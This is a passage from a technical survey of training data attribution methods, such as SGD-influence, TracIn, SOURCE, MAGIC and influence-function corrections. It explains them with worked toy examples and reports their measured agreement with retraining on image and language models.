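with the 0 in position $i$. Both terms are now single numbers instead of distributions, so one rerun is enough to check a claim. There is a small qualification, because parallel hardware can round sums differently each time, so two runs with identical settings may not match exactly. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that this accounts for only a small part of the total error in attribution.

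The practical methods avoid a rerun for every example by estimating how $F$ responds to a small change in each weight. They do this by following the change through the steps of the original run.

### From one update to the end of training

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, worked out how to do this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters on one small batch of examples at a time. If $S_t$ is the batch at step $t$ and $|S_t|$ is the number of examples in it, the update is

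$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t).$$

Now repeat the run without $z_j$, which the original run used once, at step $s$. The two runs are identical until then. At step $s$ the second run lacks one push, so its parameters $\theta'$ differ from the original ones by

$$\theta'_{s+1} - \theta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{|S_s|}\,\nabla L(z_j, \theta_s).$$

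From then on both runs use the same batches. As in the analysis by Schioppa and colleagues, each later step multiplies a small difference by about $I - \eta_t H_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss. At the end of training,

$$\theta'_T - \theta_T \approx (I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\; \frac{\eta_s}{|S_s|}\,\nabla L(z_j, \theta_s).$$

Multiplying the early change by the product of curvature terms gives the change in the parameters at the end of training. If the run used the example several times, Hara and colleagues calculate this final change for each use and add the results. The gradient of the query then converts the change in the parameters into a change in the output.

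Tracking each example's effect on the parameters forward through training separately would take about as long as retraining. Hara and colleagues instead start with the query's gradient at the end of the run and work backwards one step at a time. At each step, they take the dot product of this vector with the gradient of every example in that batch, then multiply the vector by that step's curvature factor. One pass back through the run scores every training example for one query, but it needs the parameters from every step.

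### A run of two steps

Suppose again that the model is a single number $\theta$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, so the gradient is $\theta - x$ and the curvature is 1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5 and takes one step on $x = 4$, then one on $x = 2$. The first gradient is $-4$, which moves $\theta$ from 0 to 2. The second gradient is zero, so the run ends at 2.

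Without the first step, the step on $x = 2$ starts from 0, where the gradient is $-2$, and the run ends at 1. Leaving out the 4 therefore changes the result by $-1$.

Unrolled differentiation gives the same answer. The missing push changes $\theta$ by $-2$ after the first step, and the second step multiplies this change by $1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, which leaves $-1$. The change halves because the step on $x = 2$ moves $\theta$ further when $\theta$ starts lower. Adding up the pushes without this factor gives $-2$, twice the true effect.

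TracIn adds up pushes in this way. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, score an example by how much the query's loss falls at the steps that use it, which they approximate by

$$\sum_{t\,:\,z_j \in S_t} \frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\, \nabla L(q, \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z_j, \theta_t).$$

As Hammoudeh and Lowd put it, TracIn treats the training set as fixed and follows the parameters over time. It therefore divides what happened in the run among the examples. With one example per batch, and before the approximation, the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss. In the two-step run, the 4 moved $\theta$ by 2 and the 2 moved it by 0, which adds up to the whole distance from 0 to 2. Leave-out effects don't add up like this, since removing the 4 changes the result by $-1$ and removing the 2 changes nothing.

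TracIn accurately approximates what it is designed to estimate, the change in loss at each step. On MNIST, its approximations had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. Its practical version is even less specific to the single run because it ignores the order of the data. Pruthi and colleagues see this as an improvement in one sense, since a different run would have a different order.

### Early tests and a cheaper approximation

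Hara and colleagues call the difference between the two runs SGD-influence. To test their estimate of it, they trained models on 200 examples, then reran training without each example in turn, keeping the same start and the same batches. They repeated this for 100 random samples from each of three datasets. They measured how well the estimates agreed with the retraining results using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

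For logistic regression, the average tau was between 0.93 and 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For a network with two layers of eight units, it was 0.75 on one dataset and 0.45 on the other two, compared with 0.27 to 0.54 for influence functions. A tau of 0.45 means about 72% of pairs are in the right order. So even in a tiny network with the seed fixed, estimates that followed the run were better than those that used only the finished model, but far from exact.

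The main obstacle to using the method on larger models was storage. As late as 2024, the largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling had about 300,000 parameters, according to Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Their own method, SOURCE, needs only a handful of saved models. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one, which turns the long product into a short formula. For a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, in a direction with curvature $h$, the formula multiplies the average gradient of the example by

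$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K h}}{h}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, this is 1.00 for a curvature of 1, matching the $1/h$ of an undamped influence function. For a curvature of 0.001 it is 9.95, whereas the influence function would give 1,000. The influence function describes where the parameters would settle after unlimited training, but 100 steps of size 0.1 can move them only about 10 times the gradient. Damping of $1/(\eta K)$, here 0.1, has a similar effect. Damping can therefore represent the limited length of a training run, as well as a penalty on moving away from the finished model.

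SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than TracIn and influence functions in nearly all of the tests. It had a clear advantage for models that stopped training early and for models trained on one dataset and then another, since influence functions cannot represent the order of the two stages. But although SOURCE uses methods from the single-run view, it estimates the average effect of a removal over the random choice of batches, with the starting parameters fixed. Bae and colleagues chose the average because the effect on one run may be "noisy and idiosyncratic".

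### Replaying the run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the derivative of $F$ for the actual run without these approximations. It relies on automatic differentiation, a standard technique that splits a program into elementary operations and combines their derivatives with the chain rule. Training is a very long series of such operations, and storing all their intermediate results would take terabytes even for a model trained on MNIST.

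*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that makes the calculation feasible by recomputing most of the run instead of storing it. The backward pass uses the training states in reverse order, starting from the last step. REPLAY saves the state at a few points and reruns training from the nearest earlier one to recover the states in between. It splits the run into $k$ segments, splits each segment into $k$ again when it reaches it, and continues until the segments are short enough to keep in memory. For $T$ steps, this requires storing about $k \log_k T$ states and doing about $1 + \log_k T$ training runs. With 1,000 steps and $k = 10$, that is around 30 stored states and four runs, compared with 1,000 stored states if every state is saved. The reruns must reproduce the original states, so the seed and data order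 must be fixed, as they are in the question.

REPLAY also differentiates through whatever optimizer the run used, while SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent even where the model was trained differently.

According to Ilyas and Engstrom, one MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it scores every training example. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a query took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while two earlier methods, TRAK and a leading version of influence functions, took 20 to 100 times as long. But the compute those methods need hardly grows with the number of queries. MAGIC has to go back through the whole run for each new query, so a thousand queries would take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

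### Why training has to be smooth

The derivative is useful only if it stays roughly the same when the examples' weights change a little. Ilyas and Engstrom call such training smooth. In smooth training, lowering an example's weight by 0.02 has about twice the effect of lowering it by 0.01. If the effect varies unpredictably, the derivative at the original weights is little help in predicting the effect of larger changes.

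Ordinary training often fails this requirement, and Engstrom and colleagues found that its derivatives were frequently infinite. They measure smoothness by training one model on the original data, one on slightly altered data, and one on data altered twice as much. For each parameter, they check whether the second half of the alteration moves it in the same direction as the first half, and they give more weight to parameters that move further.

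Ilyas and Engstrom found several changes that made training a small CIFAR-10 network smoother, including widening the layers, scaling down the network's final outputs, and normalising the values inside the network before each nonlinear function instead of after it. The smoothest networks were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones, which were not always smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. This makes the rest of the run smooth enough, but the scores then leave out the data's effect during those first steps.

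MAGIC's need for smooth training weakens its claim to explain a specific model. Suppose a bank has already trained its loan model with a procedure that isn't smooth. The bank can measure any one leave-out effect for that run by rerunning training, but MAGIC can't reliably predict these effects. If the bank trains a smooth version, MAGIC may predict that version's leave-out effects almost perfectly, but it isn't the model that refused the applicant. The method is therefore most useful to developers who plan for attribution before they train.

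### Removing 1% of the data

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data, repeating the run with everything else fixed, and comparing the query's actual loss with MAGIC's prediction. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the rank correlation between the two across random subsets, averaged over test images, was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on instructions and example answers, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions also had the right magnitude, whereas the earlier methods' predictions were so far off that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to show them on the same plot.

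Part of this gap may arise because the test used one particular run, while the earlier methods estimate the average over runs or the effect of a small change to the finished model. The gap still matters to anyone who uses those methods to explain a particular model. The Gemma result also covers only the fine-tuning data, because the run starts from a pretrained model. It doesn't measure the effect of the much larger body of text that Gemma learned from first.

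MAGIC's accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%. The calculation was still exact, but it gives the exact slope of $F$ at the original weights, and a removal takes a weight all the way from 1 to 0. Even a two-step run can show the difference. Suppose both steps use $x = 4$. The run goes from 0 to 2 and then to 3, and without the 4 it would stay at 0, so the true effect of removing it is $-3$. If the 4 has weight $w$, the run ends at

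$$4w - w^2.$$

The slope at $w = 1$ is 2, so the exact derivative predicts a change of $-2$. This correctly adds the effects of skipping each step alone, which are $-1$ each. But when the first step is skipped, the second would have moved $\theta$ by 2 instead of 1, so skipping both changes the result by $-3$. The derivative is already exact, so computing it more accurately would not remove this error.

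### Many queries from fewer replays

The amount of computation per query matters when studying a model's behaviour across hundreds of inputs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce it by replaying combinations of queries. Differentiation is linear, so adding two queries' gradients before the backward pass gives the sum of their two lists of scores. They replay a limited number of such combinations, then approximate each query's list by the closest mixture of the measured lists. To find the right mixtures, they need one additional forward pass through training for each replay.

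The best choice of combinations depends on the goal. One version, MAGE, is designed to recover the whole table of scores with the smallest total error. This favours queries with large scores, and on CIFAR-10 a quarter of the queries accounted for 99% of the total squared size of the scores. The other version, SPELL, weights every query equally, which suits the LDS.

They tested both on a CIFAR-10 classifier and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories. For each model, they used 500 queries and retrained 300 times with the seed fixed and a random 1% of the data removed. The table shows the average rank correlations, including those from replaying some queries one by one and using the results to estimate the rest.

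| Replays | Method | CIFAR-10 classifier | Story model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Individual queries | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 50 | SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | Individual queries | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 | MAGIC | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With a fifth of the replays, SPELL reaches about half of MAGIC's correlation. That could be enough to find training data worth checking, but it loses most of the precision that distinguishes MAGIC from earlier methods. Results can also differ widely between queries, which an average doesn't show. In a larger test with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries and 500 replays, MAGE scored 0.92 on the quarter of queries with the largest scores and 0.35 on the quarter with the smallest, while SPELL scored 0.76 and 0.59. Someone who needs to explain one particular decision would still do better to run a separate replay for it.

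When Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the data instead of 1%, MAGIC's correlation fell to 0.78 for the classifier but stayed above 0.99 for the story model.

The forward pass in this method comes from *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026), which also fixes the seed and the data order but uses higher-order terms as well as the slope. In the run that uses $x = 4$ twice, let $u = 1 - w$ be the amount of weight removed, so that the run ends at $3 - 2u - u^2$. A first-order method keeps only the $-2u$, but adding the second-order term gives the true change of $-3$ at $u = 1$. With many examples there are too many higher-order terms to compute separately, because each pair of examples has its own second-order term and each group of three has its own third-order term. Gunn instead changes all the weights at once in a random direction and carries the terms of every order through the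 training program. Combining the results from many random directions gives an estimate for any small set of examples, and the query can be chosen afterwards.

In theory this can make the error arbitrarily small, although halving it takes about four times as much computation and storage. The guarantee depends on the higher-order terms shrinking quickly enough, an assumption that Gunn calls stability. The evidence for this assumption so far is a small set of experiments on microgpt, a toy language model.

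### What happens to the empty place

All these methods fix the seed and the data order, which sounds as if only the data changes. But an example has a place in a batch, and something has to happen to that place when the example goes. Suppose the data come in the order 4, 2, 0, 6, in batches of two, with the same loss, learning rate and starting point as before. Each step averages the gradients in its batch, and the run ends at 2.25. There are at least four ways to remove the 4:

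| What happens to the empty place | Batches | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays empty, and the step still divides by two | {–, 2}, {0, 6} | 1.75 | −0.50 |
| The batch shrinks, and the step divides by one | {2}, {0, 6} | 2.00 | −0.25 |
| All the later examples move up | {2, 0}, {6} | 3.25 | +1.00 |
| The last example fills it | {6, 2}, {0} | 1.00 | −1.25 |

Every row has the same starting point, the same remaining data and no randomness, but the 4 raised the result in some rows and lowered it in others.

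Larger batches don't remove the difference between the first two rows. If a batch of $B$ examples has average gradient $G$ and the removed example has gradient $g$, leaving its place empty changes the batch gradient by $-g/B$. Shrinking the batch changes it by $(G - g)/(B - 1)$. Both changes get smaller at the same rate as $B$ grows. Leaving the place empty removes only the example's contribution. Shrinking the batch also gives the other examples slightly more weight, so its effect depends on how the example's gradient differs from theirs.

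Hara and colleagues leave the removed example's place empty and keep the original divisor, and Ilyas and Engstrom do the same by setting the example's weight to zero. A weight can be lowered gradually from 1 to 0, which is a technical advantage over moving examples between batches. Leaving the place empty also fits Lewis's rule about keeping the actual past.

Deleting a document and rerunning the program would instead change the batches, and the smaller dataset might also mean fewer steps and a learning rate that falls sooner. That rerun may be the better answer if the question is what the model would have been like had nobody collected the document, because the program would have filled its batches from whatever data it had. We can use Lewis's rule to choose between the two only after specifying whether the imagined past departs from the actual one when the program reads the document or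 when someone collects it.

Researchers must also choose how many uses of an example to remove. Deng and colleagues test their estimates against runs that leave out an example at one step but keep its other uses. In the run that used $x = 4$ twice, leaving it out at one step changes the result by $-1$, while removing it altogether changes the result by $-3$. The single-step effect is useful for deciding what to train on at a particular step, but it doesn't measure how the model would have differed without the example.

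An example's effect depends on when the run used it, even if the method of removing it is fixed. In the first two-step run, with $x = 4$ and then $x = 2$, removing the 4 changed the result by $-1$. If the 2 comes first, the run ends at 2.5 with the 4 and at 1 without it, so removing the 4 changes the result by $-1.5$. On the single-run view, each number is correct for its own run, and their average, $-1.25$, is not correct for either.

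## When first-order estimates predict the effect of removal

For a real model, we usually have to estimate the effect of a removal, whichever counterfactual we choose. The practical methods find how fast the model's behaviour changes as an example's weight changes, then extrapolate from that rate to a weight of zero. How well this works can be tested, and the competing views imply different results. If influence functions are accurate for little beyond a small adjustment to the finished model, as Bae and colleagues argue, computing them more precisely should barely improve their agreement with retraining. If they fail because of poor computation or noisy measurements, greater precision should help a good deal. If the effect depends on the path of the particular training run, methods that follow that path should succeed where the others fail. Since 2025, several groups have corrected one source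 of error at a time and compared the results with retraining.

### Few training examples for each parameter

As with the mean of four numbers, influence functions underestimate a removal when the example supplied a noticeable share of the curvature, because they ignore the loss of that share. Write $H_{-T}$ for the Hessian of the summed loss without the set $T$, measured at the original parameters. A better estimate of the change in the parameters is

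$$\hat\theta_{-T} - \hat\theta \approx H_{-T}^{-1} \sum_{i \in T} \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta).$$

This is a Newton step, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss on the remaining data. It is exact for least squares. But each set of removed examples needs its own matrix inversion, and the estimate for a set is no longer the sum of the estimates for its members, so sorting examples by score no longer finds the most influential set.

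Rubinstein and Hopkins propose a compromise, the rescaled influence function, which computes the Newton step for removing each example alone and adds the steps together. In least squares and logistic regression, this is equivalent to the leverage correction described earlier, so it adds very little computation.

Removing both the 3 and the 10 from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 lowers the mean from 4 to 1.5, a change of $-2.5$. The ordinary estimates add up to $-1.25$ and the rescaled ones to $-1.67$, while the Newton step gives exactly $-2.5$. The rescaled estimates are too small because each accounts for the curvature lost by removing its own number, but not for the curvature lost by removing both.

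Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method by fitting logistic regressions to five datasets of images, emails and sounds. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, either at random or in clusters of similar examples, and refitted the model each time. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the change. The rescaled estimates were close to the true change in nearly every case and almost matched the Newton step.

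The shortfall depends on the ratio of parameters to training examples. The email model has 3,294 parameters and 4,137 training examples. In a least-squares fit of that size with no penalty on large parameters, the average leverage would be 0.8, so a typical influence estimate would be a fifth of the true effect. A penalty reduces leverage and therefore the shortfall. With 1,800 images of dogs and fish and 2,048 parameters, ordinary influence functions were accurate only under a strong penalty. With 40,000 film reviews and 512 parameters, the ordinary and rescaled estimates were similar, but the ordinary ones became less accurate with fewer reviews.

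These results also explain why influence functions often rank removals correctly while understating their effects. If examples have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies every estimate by about the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If leverage varies, the ranking can be wrong too. In a classifier of cats and dogs, ordinary influence functions ranked some removed sets in the wrong order, and rescaling corrected this. The LDS could miss this problem, because large random subsets tend to have similar average leverage.

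Rubinstein and Hopkins also prove that, for least squares on random data with $n$ examples and $d$ parameters, the gap between their estimate and the Newton step is relatively small as long as the number of removed examples is well below $n/\sqrt{d}$. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions covers only about $n/d^2$ removals. With 10,000 examples and 100 parameters, these limits are 1,000 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Influence functions may still work well when more examples are removed, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

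Leverage can show that an estimate is unreliable without retraining the model. In the two-parameter model from earlier, the example solely responsible for the prediction of 3 has a gradient of zero and a leverage of 1. The ordinary estimate is zero, which looks like a normal score. The rescaled estimate is zero divided by zero, which correctly indicates that the effect of removal can't be determined from the finished model. But the simple formula for leverage applies to models such as logistic regression, the only kind Rubinstein and Hopkins tested. Neural networks have no equivalent that takes as little computation.

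### Approximations to the curvature

For a neural network, even the ordinary estimate requires an approximate Hessian. The crudest approximation is the identity matrix, which treats curvature as equal in every direction and reduces the influence function to a dot product of two gradients. More accurate methods start from the Gauss–Newton matrix and usually ignore interactions between layers, leaving one block per layer.

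A single block can still be too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has $10^{12}$ entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the block with two matrices of a million entries each, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. This approximation assumes that the inputs and the gradients are statistically independent.

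K-FAC's independence assumption can give the wrong curvature even for a single weight. The weight's gradient is its input $a$ times the output gradient $s$, and its curvature is the average of $a^2 s^2$. Suppose $a$ and $s$ are both 2 on half the examples and both 0 on the rest. The true average is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $s^2$ and gets $2 \times 2 = 4$, so an influence estimate based on it would be twice as large as it should be. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, would give 8 here because it measures the curvature along each of K-FAC's directions directly, but it can't correct the directions themselves.

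In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested whether these differences affect attribution. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and compared the influence scores from each approximation with the results of retraining on 100 random halves of the data. They used 50 seeds for each half, or about 5,000 retrainings per setting. More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The full Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix did best, followed by Gauss–Newton blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Deeper networks had a lower LDS with every approximation. The differences between approximations shrank near the end of training.

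They also measured the error in the approximate curvature. If $\hat H$ is the approximation and $v$ is a training gradient, then $H\hat H^{-1}v$ should equal $v$, and the error is the squared distance between them relative to the size of $v$. For an eight-layer network, the table shows how much each successive simplification from the full Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total error and to the total loss of LDS.

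| Simplification | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of lost LDS, 10 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of lost LDS, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Gauss–Newton to separate layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

After 10 epochs (passes through the data), replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix caused very little of the curvature error but most of the lost agreement with retraining. Researchers can measure the curvature error without retraining for removals, at least on small networks, but it is a poor guide to how much a particular simplification will harm the attributions.

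The loss of accuracy from ignoring curvature altogether is clearer in a larger model. Testing LoRIF, Li and colleagues computed scores for GPT-2 small on about 233,000 passages. The plain gradient product had an LDS of 0.058. LoGRA, which compressed gradients by the same amount but corrected for curvature, reached 0.312. EK-FAC, which doesn't compress the training gradients, reached 0.394 but took 20 hours to answer 487 queries, compared with three and a half minutes for LoGRA.

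EK-FAC also has a ceiling, because extra computation can't remove the error in its directions. LiSSA, the iterative method that Koh and Liang used, has no such ceiling but may need thousands of iterations. In a direction with curvature $h$, after $K$ iterations of step size $\alpha$, it approximates $1/h$ by

$$\frac{1 - (1 - \alpha h)^K}{h}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 iterations, this is almost exact for a curvature of 0.1 but only 1% of the correct value for a curvature of 0.0001. Stopping early therefore implicitly damps the low-curvature directions. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen et al., 2025) shows that good influence estimates depend heavily on these directions.

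ASTRA starts from EK-FAC's result and refines it iteratively over hundreds of steps. Influence functions computed this way reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when averaged over several trained models. On a convolutional network, the averaged version scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC influence functions, though some of that improvement may come from the averaging.

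This result is evidence against the strongest form of the view that influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining. Bae and colleagues had found that solver error was tiny compared with the other gaps between the estimate and retraining. If those gaps accounted for all the disagreement, a better solver would have little effect. Wang and colleagues, who include Bae, found that it helped substantially. The two results are compatible because the earlier one concerned single removals, where noise is severe, while the LDS uses large random subsets and averages over seeds. Influence functions can therefore give some information about the average effect of retraining, although an LDS of 0.5 or 0.6 leaves a good deal unexplained.

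### The optimizer and the learning rate

Methods that follow the training run avoid some of these problems but have others. Deng and colleagues divide their errors into three kinds:

- **Configuration error** arises when the formula doesn't match how the model was trained, for example because it assumes a different optimizer, batch composition or learning-rate schedule.
- **Algorithm error** comes from approximations in the calculation, above all the extrapolation from a tiny change in weight.
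- **System error** comes from rounding and from hardware that doesn't repeat a calculation exactly.

The target is the single-step effect mentioned earlier, the change in the query's loss when one update omits the example. When training passes through the data only once, this is the same as leaving the example out completely. With three passes, the example still appears in the other two, so a good score on this target is weaker evidence about the effect of full removal.

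The most important configuration error concerns the optimizer. Methods such as SGD-influence assume that each update is proportional to the batch gradient, but most large models are trained with AdamW. AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and, leaving aside its weight decay, updates each parameter by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + c},$$

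where the hats mark a correction for the short history early in training and $c$ is a tiny constant. At the first step, $\hat m$ is the gradient and $\hat v$ is its square, so the parameter moves by almost exactly $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose the gradient is 6 and leaving out an example lowers it to 2. The step stays the same, but the SGD formula predicts a change of $4\eta$. The removal does change both running averages, so it affects later steps in a way that the SGD formula doesn't track.

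Deng and colleagues' corrected method, AdamW-influence, tracks how removing data changes the parameters and AdamW's two running averages at each step. This takes about three times as much memory and computation. They tested it on small networks trained on MNIST, on GPT-2, and on Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The table gives the rank correlations with the measured effects for models trained with AdamW.

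| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

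The accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the formula matches the optimizer. When Deng and colleagues trained an MNIST network with plain SGD at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the SGD formula scored 0.707 and the AdamW formula only 0.047. A mismatch is also the easiest error to detect, because anyone with the training configuration can check which optimizer was used.

The remaining error grows with the learning rate. Larger steps take the two runs further apart, so a straight-line approximation to each update is less accurate. The error also grows with the number of steps left after the removal, because every step adds some. In one set of GPT-2 runs, doubling the number of training passages doubled the steps from 48 to 96. The correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at $10^{-5}$. For removals near the end of training on MNIST,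 the corrected method was almost perfect at every learning rate shown.

These runs are very short. The Llama run had 512 examples in batches of eight, so it ended after 64 steps, while its learning rate was still in a rise scheduled to last 100. Even in this short run, at the highest learning rate, the corrected method only weakly predicted the effect of a removal.

Deng and colleagues attribute nearly all the remaining error to the first-order extrapolation. Some of it probably comes from their method's other approximations, since it also approximates each step's Hessian by products of gradients and, for the language models, tracks only a small random sample of the parameters. An exact derivative might be more accurate, but they didn't test one.

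### A warning computed from the original run

Deng and colleagues also derive a way to estimate which scores have the largest errors without any retraining. Let $\delta_t$ be the predicted difference between the parameters of the two runs at step $t$, and $e_t$ the error in that prediction. Each step carries the old error forward and adds a new one, $r_t$:

$$e_{t+1} = (I - A_t)\,e_t - r_t,$$

where $A_t$ describes how the update depends on the current parameters. If $A_t$ is small, the final error is roughly the sum of the new errors with the sign reversed. For parameter $i$, the new error has a size of about

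$$|r_{t,i}| \sim \eta_t\left(\frac{\|\delta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}} + \frac{[H_t\delta_t]_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}\right).$$

The first error term arises because the curvature changes as the parameters move, and the second because AdamW divides by an average that the removal also changes. Both grow with the square of the difference between the runs, so when removing an example moves the parameters twice as far, the predicted effect doubles but the error roughly quadruples.

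Calculating the proxy uses quantities that AdamW-influence already tracks, plus one Hessian-vector product at each step. To check the proxy, Deng and colleagues measured the true error for all 4,992 training images in each of four tests on MNIST, with two networks and two learning rates. The rank correlation between the proxy and the size of the true error ranged from 0.83 to 0.89.

This check is promising but limited. Examples with large effects tend to have large errors, so a proxy could rank the errors well just by picking out influential examples. Someone who relies on a score needs to know how large the error is compared with the predicted effect, and the test doesn't measure that. The test also measures errors in the parameters rather than in the answer to a query. The formula drops constants, so it can rank scores by reliability but can't provide error bars. No one has reported testing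 the formula on a language model.

An experiment on choosing training data indirectly supports the same account of the error. At each step, Deng and colleagues scored candidate images by their predicted effect on the validation loss $K$ steps later and trained on the half with the best scores. On MNIST, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. Looking further ahead helped only when the learning rate was low enough for the prediction to hold.

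### A full run and a hundred steps

MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the actual training run, so it avoids the wrong optimizer and the approximate Hessian. Its failures therefore show the limits of extrapolation more directly. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested it on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters that learned arithmetic from scratch.

Half the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats, or families. Worked examples, verbal procedures and code traces show multi-step calculations, while primitive facts are single operations such as $88 \times 2 = 176$. None of the training problems added first and then multiplied, but all 200 test problems required this. The larger model eventually solved all 200. Lee and colleagues scored each block of 512 tokens (here bytes and digits, not words) by its effect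 on the loss for the correct solutions.

For the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation overflowed. MAGIC carries a gradient backwards through training, and its size grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. That sounds slow, but the growth compounds:

$$1.004^{30{,}518} \approx 10^{53}, \qquad 1.005^{30{,}518} \approx 10^{66}.$$

Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold numbers up to about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A gradient that starts with size 1 at the end of the run passes this limit after roughly 18,000 to 22,000 steps backward, so the scores for the first 27% to 42% of the run should be lost. Lee and colleagues found that 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers, slightly more than this rough estimate.

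A number format with a wider range would not solve the underlying problem. Removing one block of text can't change the model's loss by a factor of $10^{53}$. A derivative of that size is accurate only for changes in the block's weight that are far too small to matter, and it is almost useless for predicting the effect of changing the weight from 1 to 0.

Lee and colleagues tried to fix the calculation by clipping, which caps the size of the gradient during the backward pass. This made all the scores finite, but they were no longer exact derivatives. For two seeds, the LDS was 0.217 and 0.168, neither distinguishable from chance, but each test used only 12 retrained subsets. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.2 from 12 pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.7. The result therefore gives no reason to trust the clipped scores, but it doesn't prove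 them worthless.

Short stretches of training gave very different results. For the larger model, Lee and colleagues started from four saved checkpoints, trained for 100 more steps on new text, and attributed only those steps. They then retrained from the same checkpoint 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the blocks, and compared the results for eight queries.

| Stage of learning | Problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Range over queries |
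|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

A simple gradient product at the starting checkpoint reached only 0.13 and 0.21 in the two windows where it was tested on a model of this size. So following the run for even 100 steps made a large difference.

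Accuracy fell quickly as the windows got longer. For the smaller model with batches of 256 blocks, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. With batches of 512, windows of 25 steps scored 0.97 to 0.99. A window with batches of 64 scored only 0.08, but it also had more steps, because the amount of text was fixed. Lee and colleagues therefore don't attribute the decline to batch size or the number of steps alone.

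The accuracy of the estimates also depended on training settings. AdamW's update has an infinite derivative where the average squared gradient is zero, so differentiating it requires a small constant inside the square root. In one window, the scores were not finite without the constant, but the LDS was 0.96 with a value of $10^{-6}$. At $10^{-4}$ or above, the model never learned arithmetic. No value tested both let the model learn and gave stable scores for the full run.

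In the successful windows, removing 1% of the blocks changed the loss by around 0.1% to 1% of its value, and MAGIC ranked these small changes almost perfectly. But these removals only affect training after the checkpoint, so the model keeps everything it learned earlier. In the last window, the model could already solve 174 problems, so most of the data that taught it to solve them lies outside the window.

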